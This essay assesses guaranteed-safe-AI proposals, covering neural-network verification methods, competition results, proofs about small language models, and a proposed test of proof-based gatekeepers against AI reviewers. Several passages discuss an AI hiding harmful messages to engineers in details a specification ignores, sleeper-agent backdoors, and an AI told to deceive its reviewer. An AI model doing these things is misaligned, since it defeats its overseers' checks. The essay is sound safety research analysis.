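Power grids had explicit operating rules before anyone proposed an AI controller. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes these rules: supply must equal demand, power flows and voltages must stay within limits, and the system must remain stable after plausible failures. Proving that an AI follows them would not show that anyone could write similar rules for a chatbot.

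Power grids were not always so well specified. The American industry set up its reliability council in 1968, after a huge blackout in 1965, and the council's standards became mandatory only after another blackout in 2003. This shows that people can turn an open domain into a closed one, which is a point in favour of guaranteed safe AI. But it took decades, and people learned from failures that society survived, which may not be possible with the worst failures of advanced AI.

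Even in a domain that looks closed, a specification can also omit details that an AI could exploit. One of the people who wrote the 2024 framework paper worried that a malicious AI might design a machine, prove that the design meets its specification, and hide harmful messages to the engineers in details that the specification ignores. This author expected that penalising needless complexity during training would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and hoped to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025. The experiment would follow Anthropic's "sleeper agents" research, in which researchers trained AI models to hide bad behaviour and then tested whether safety training removed it.

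The experiment does not appear to have taken place. About a month before the end of 2025, ARIA announced that it was cancelling its machine learning award, where the work would have fitted best. None of the 22 theory projects that ARIA listed in August 2026 has a title that suggests such an experiment, though someone may have run one without announcing it. It would have been a useful test because it had a date and its result could have embarrassed its sponsor. A critic replied at the time that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out, and that failing to find a hidden message is much weaker than a guarantee.

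Researchers could learn more about open domains from small experiments if they made the model wrong on purpose. An outside team could change the simulator after the engineers had finished their proof, without telling them how, and record whether the monitor detected the change before the system became unsafe. The published bandit experiment is even easier to adapt. Its list of theories always included the true one, but someone could use the public code to add a rule that no listed theory includes, such as a large bonus when two particular features appear together, and count the explosions.

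## Proving things about the neural network itself

A gatekeeper can treat the AI as a black box, but critics who want results about frontier models may ask for a theorem about the model itself, such as that no prompt shorter than 1,000 words makes it give instructions for a nerve agent. A few theorems about frontier models are easy to prove. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds mentions that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words lie between 0 and 1. That is true of every language model, so it rules nothing out. To prove anything more useful, a verifier has to follow a whole range of inputs through the network's arithmetic.

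### How bounds come loose

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds up the results. Most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Running this calculation once tests a single input, but interval propagation covers a range of inputs by replacing each number with a lower and an upper limit.

If *x* is between 0 and 1 and *y* is between 2 and 3, then *x* + *y* is between 2 and 4. Multiplying *x* by −5 gives a number between −5 and 0. The bend turns a range of −2 to 3 into 0 to 3. The verifier repeats these steps layer by layer, and the final limits contain every output the network can produce from those inputs.

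Interval propagation takes little compute, but it doesn't account for how numbers depend on each other. Omohundro's example is *x* − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval propagation treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated. It therefore calculates a minimum of 0 − 1 and a maximum of 1 − 0, and returns a range of −1 to 1.

In a network, this error can compound. Suppose one layer turns *a* and *b* into *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and the next takes half the sum and half the difference of those two numbers. The second layer's outputs are just *a* and *b* again. If both start between −1 and 1, they also end there. But interval propagation gives the first layer's outputs a range of −2 to 2, and then gives the second layer's outputs the same range. Every further pair of layers doubles it. If the network finally converts *a* into a probability with the standard formula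 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), the bounds look like this:

| Layers | True range of *a* | Interval bound on *a* | Resulting bound on the probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 12% to 88% |
| 4 | −1 to 1 | −4 to 4 | 1.8% to 98.2% |
| 6 | −1 to 1 | −8 to 8 | 0.03% to 99.97% |
| 10 | −1 to 1 | −32 to 32 | 0% to 100%, to ten decimal places |

The true probability never leaves the range of 27 to 73 per cent, but after ten layers the bound is vacuous.

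### Paying for precision

A verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the problem, a method called branch and bound. If it cuts the range of *x* into 1,000 equal pieces and bounds each piece separately, it finds that *x* − *x* is always within 0.001 of zero. It has to split further only where the bound is still too loose to settle the question.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A network with five inputs, each cut into ten, needs 100,000 boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each in half gives a number of boxes with 925 digits. Verifiers for larger networks therefore often split the problem by whether a particular neuron's output is zero or positive. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although a good verifier can usually rule out most of them in large groups.

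Another remedy is to track how the numbers depend on shared unknowns. If the verifier stores the first layer's outputs as *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, it can work out that half their sum is exactly *a*. Sets described this way, called zonotopes, avoid much of the looseness. But bends in the network introduce new unknowns, so the description grows with depth. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook that Omohundro cites, notes that limiting the size of the description saves time but loses precision.

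*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compares the two methods on a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. On six samples, intervals gave no guarantee about the effect of small changes 128 or more characters away. Zonotopes still gave one at 1,024 characters, but took 135 seconds, compared with 3 for intervals. On a model that reads whole words, the same budget was far too small. With eight times the budget, the guarantee at a distance of 1,024 words kept a tenth of its short-range strength on 76 per cent of the documents.

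### What the best verifiers can handle

Since 2020 researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. The organisers run every verifier on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. The problems included these:

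| Network | Parameters | What the verifier had to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence, and everything in a box around them, get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network's advice on turning obeys ten rules |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | An image keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
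| Power-flow predictor | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions break the grid's physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when selected pixels, or all of them, change slightly |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a more precise method related to interval propagation. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having Claude write the code. The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and a year later there were 13 verifiers and 30 sets.

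The 94 per cent partly reflects how people choose the problems. Participants vote on what goes into the main track, and many of the networks are small or simplified. The vision transformers have the same basic design as a language model but only two or three layers. The sentence classifier comes closest to a safety check for chatbots, since its data include requests for medical advice and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. But a language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that classifies those numbers.

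Networks also tend to lose accuracy when developers train them to be easy to verify. One set of verification problems used image classifiers trained this way. One classifier correctly labelled 84 per cent of a standard collection of small photographs, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 per cent would keep their correct label under very small changes. For a similar network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Of 60,000 such problems, 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

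Outsiders can't check these results as easily as a proof in Lean. The competition does not yet require verifiers to produce proof certificates, though the organisers hope to eventually. Verifiers have bugs, and the one in fourth place had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, is tiny by the standards of language models. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many. The properties are also much narrower than a safety specification. A proof that a photograph of a cat keeps its label under slight changes covers much less than a proof about every possible prompt.

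### From toy transformers to GPT-2

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs about a network by first working out how it does its job. They trained very small, one-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a list. Running such a model on every possible list proves how accurate it is, but even with four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 17 million lists. If the researcher knows that the model works by attending most to the largest number, a proof can cover many lists at once.

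Gross and colleagues found that understanding the model better gave shorter proofs, but that small irregularities in the weights, which follow no pattern anyone can exploit, were a key obstacle. A proof has to allow for the errors from these irregularities all adding up in the worst direction, and the total grows quickly. They suggested that researchers might have to settle for arguments about typical cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later studies that used the method, and treats it mainly as a way to grade explanations of how networks work.

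Researchers have since moved to real language models, but have had to weaken the guarantee. *BlockCert* (2025) applies a theorem, checked in Lean, to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The theorem bounds the total error from replacing parts of a model with simpler approximations, given a bound on the error of each part. Those bounds on the parts came from measurements on a set of test prompts, so *BlockCert* does not claim a formal guarantee for all inputs.

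*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It tested whether the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) would stay the same under small changes to the numbers that represent each input token. The method certified that the top prediction would stay ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for 20 of 50. These results are not strict proofs, because part of the error estimate comes from sampling, with a safety factor of two.

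The changes were also no more than about 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the results do not cover replacing even one word. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time. In those cases a better verifier would not help, because the property to be proved, that the prediction stays the same, is false.

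Computing time also rises steeply with model size. Zhang and colleagues needed about 22 seconds per input for one test on the second layer of GPT-2. A similar test on a version with nearly three times as many parameters took about 2,700 seconds.

Ladner and Althoff avoided some of this computation by working on one layer at a time. Researchers use simplified stand-ins to interpret layers, and the two proved limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the original layer. They did this for parts of models as large as Llama 3.2 1B, but write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. To join the layers into one proof, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls within the input range they assumed for the next. In one GPT-2 example, the range they had verified was about five times too small.

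Strict bounds exist for somewhat larger models, but they are lower bounds on risk, and a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fixed a prompt and explored the tree of possible answers, favouring branches that seemed likely to turn harmful. The total probability of the harmful answers they found is a lower bound on the true risk. For a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, asked about the best ways to rob a bank, this bound was about 1 in 750,000 at one setting. The upper bound was 10 per cent, but it came from ordinary sampling and held with only 95 per cent confidence. More sampling would lower it, but developers already have that kind of evidence.

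None of these results sets a strict and useful upper limit on the chance that a whole language model does harm, and all the models studied are far smaller than frontier models.

### The dispute over project 3

Advocates once hoped for more, and Project 3 in *Provably Safe AI* was a library of machine learning methods with provable bounds on their behaviour. In the thread that led to the lock wager, Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would produce such a library with nontrivial bounds. He expected trouble from the many formats computers use for decimal numbers and from graphics processors (GPUs) that do not always give the same result twice.

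Both problems come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can differ from one run to the next. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds said that a proof that ignores rounding is irrelevant to the real model.

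Omohundro replied that a verifier can use an interval that contains every possible result, here 100 to 101, and prove that the final interval does not overlap the unsafe region, so it doesn't need to predict the exact result. He saw no problem with the number formats, because as far as he knew they all have precise definitions. Some processors do not guarantee the last bit of functions such as sine and cosine, but he called that an annoyance rather than a real problem.

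Another commenter answered that on a model like the largest Llama 3, the intervals would grow so wide that the bound would be useless, as had happened even with tiny models on toy tasks. Omohundro accepted that simple interval arithmetic can have this problem because it ignores correlations, as when it treats the two terms in *x* − *x* as independent. He pointed to methods that track correlations, to branch and bound, and to AI theorem provers that might find the true bound. The commenter replied that tracking every correlation takes exponential time.

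The commenter also made a stronger argument, that an adversary who controlled the order of every sum might be able to push the model into dangerous behaviour. If so, the true range of outputs is wide, and even a better prover could not correctly prove a narrower one. Assuming that rounding errors are effectively random would avoid this problem, and the commenter thought that assumption reasonable. Guaranteed safe AI allows such an assumption as part of the world model, but the guarantee would then depend on nobody tampering with the hardware.

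So far, Omohundro has been right that rounding is manageable for small networks. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for it when running on ordinary processors. Rounding still causes some trouble, since Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one system and invalid on another. In 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous bounds are feasible. They clearly are feasible for small networks, but nobody has shown that they are for models the size of the largest Llama 3.

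### A guarantee about the output

Omohundro conceded in the same exchange that trying to bound transformers may not be fruitful. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise agrees that the weights of large models are largely intractable. Their main answer is that the guarantee does not have to be about the weights. They would let the AI do any calculations, but require it to produce a program, a control policy or a simple network, with a proof that that output meets the specification. Omohundro wrote that an AI that cannot do this "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

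This makes the competition's small networks more relevant than they seem. A frontier model could train a controller with a few thousand parameters and hand it to a verifier like α,β-CROWN, much as engineers already verify learned controllers in simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention extracting a readable policy from a black-box model. They consider it an empirical question in each domain whether this is easier than building a readable world model.

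The reply is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can verify a frontier model's weights, but it gives up the most literal form of the critics' demand, a theorem about the weights. Such a theorem would cover everything the model does, not only what passes through a gatekeeper.

### Would anyone accept the cost?

The commenter on project 3 thought that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. A company that waited for proofs would lose business to competitors that didn't.

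Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to replacing general AI with verified tools. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people would still use unverified models for those jobs. He also thinks an AI that only answers questions would not stay that way, because somebody would ask it in a loop for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

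Omohundro disagrees on both points. He claims that an AI that accepts only formal specifications and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well. That is hard to believe for requests like writing a funny speech or calming an angry customer, because nobody knows how to specify success. His answer to the loop is more convincing. He wants infrastructure that rejects unproved actions no matter who sends them, so that turning a tool into an agent would not be enough to do serious damage.

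How much gatekeepers would burden users depends on what counts as dangerous. If they guarded only DNA synthesisers and grid controls, most businesses would hardly notice them, but they would leave many routes to harm open. If every email an AI agent sends needed a proof, because some emails are fraudulent, the agent would be nearly useless. Neither side has quantified this trade-off.

### A fair test on a frontier model

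Outsiders could get such numbers by choosing 1,000 tasks that people actually give to AI agents and having the same frontier model attempt them with and without a gatekeeper. They would then measure three things together, because a gatekeeper can avoid errors by blocking everything or avoid hindering the model by allowing everything.

One measure is the share of useful tasks that get through. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked for such an estimate, weighted by economic value. Li and Wang's tests on Rust programs give partial evidence for software, but people had written the theorems beforehand. A fair test would include the work of writing the specification.

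Evaluators should count that work along with computing time and delay, and consider how often people can reuse the specification. A month of expert labour is reasonable for a specification that covers a million grid commands, but absurd for a single command.

It is harder to measure how often the gatekeeper passes harmful actions. The proofs should prevent violations of the specification, so the test would look for actions that satisfy it and still do harm. People who did not write the specification should judge whether an action is harmful. Suppose the model on its own causes harm in 10 of the 1,000 tasks, and the gatekeeper passes 400 tasks, none of which causes harm. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of harm among tasks that pass could still be as high as 0.75 per cent, not much below the original 1 per cent. Supporting a much lower limit would require many more harmless passes, or a determined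 but unsuccessful attempt by attackers to find a harmful action that passes.

The test should also compare the gatekeeper with a realistic competitor, a second AI model that reviews the first one's actions. Many companies would prefer this option, which requires no formal specification. If the reviewer passed 850 of the tasks and missed one harmful action, most buyers would choose it over a gatekeeper that passed 400 and missed none. Advocates expect proofs to do better when the AI is trying to deceive its reviewer, so the test should include tasks where the experimenters have told the AI to do so.
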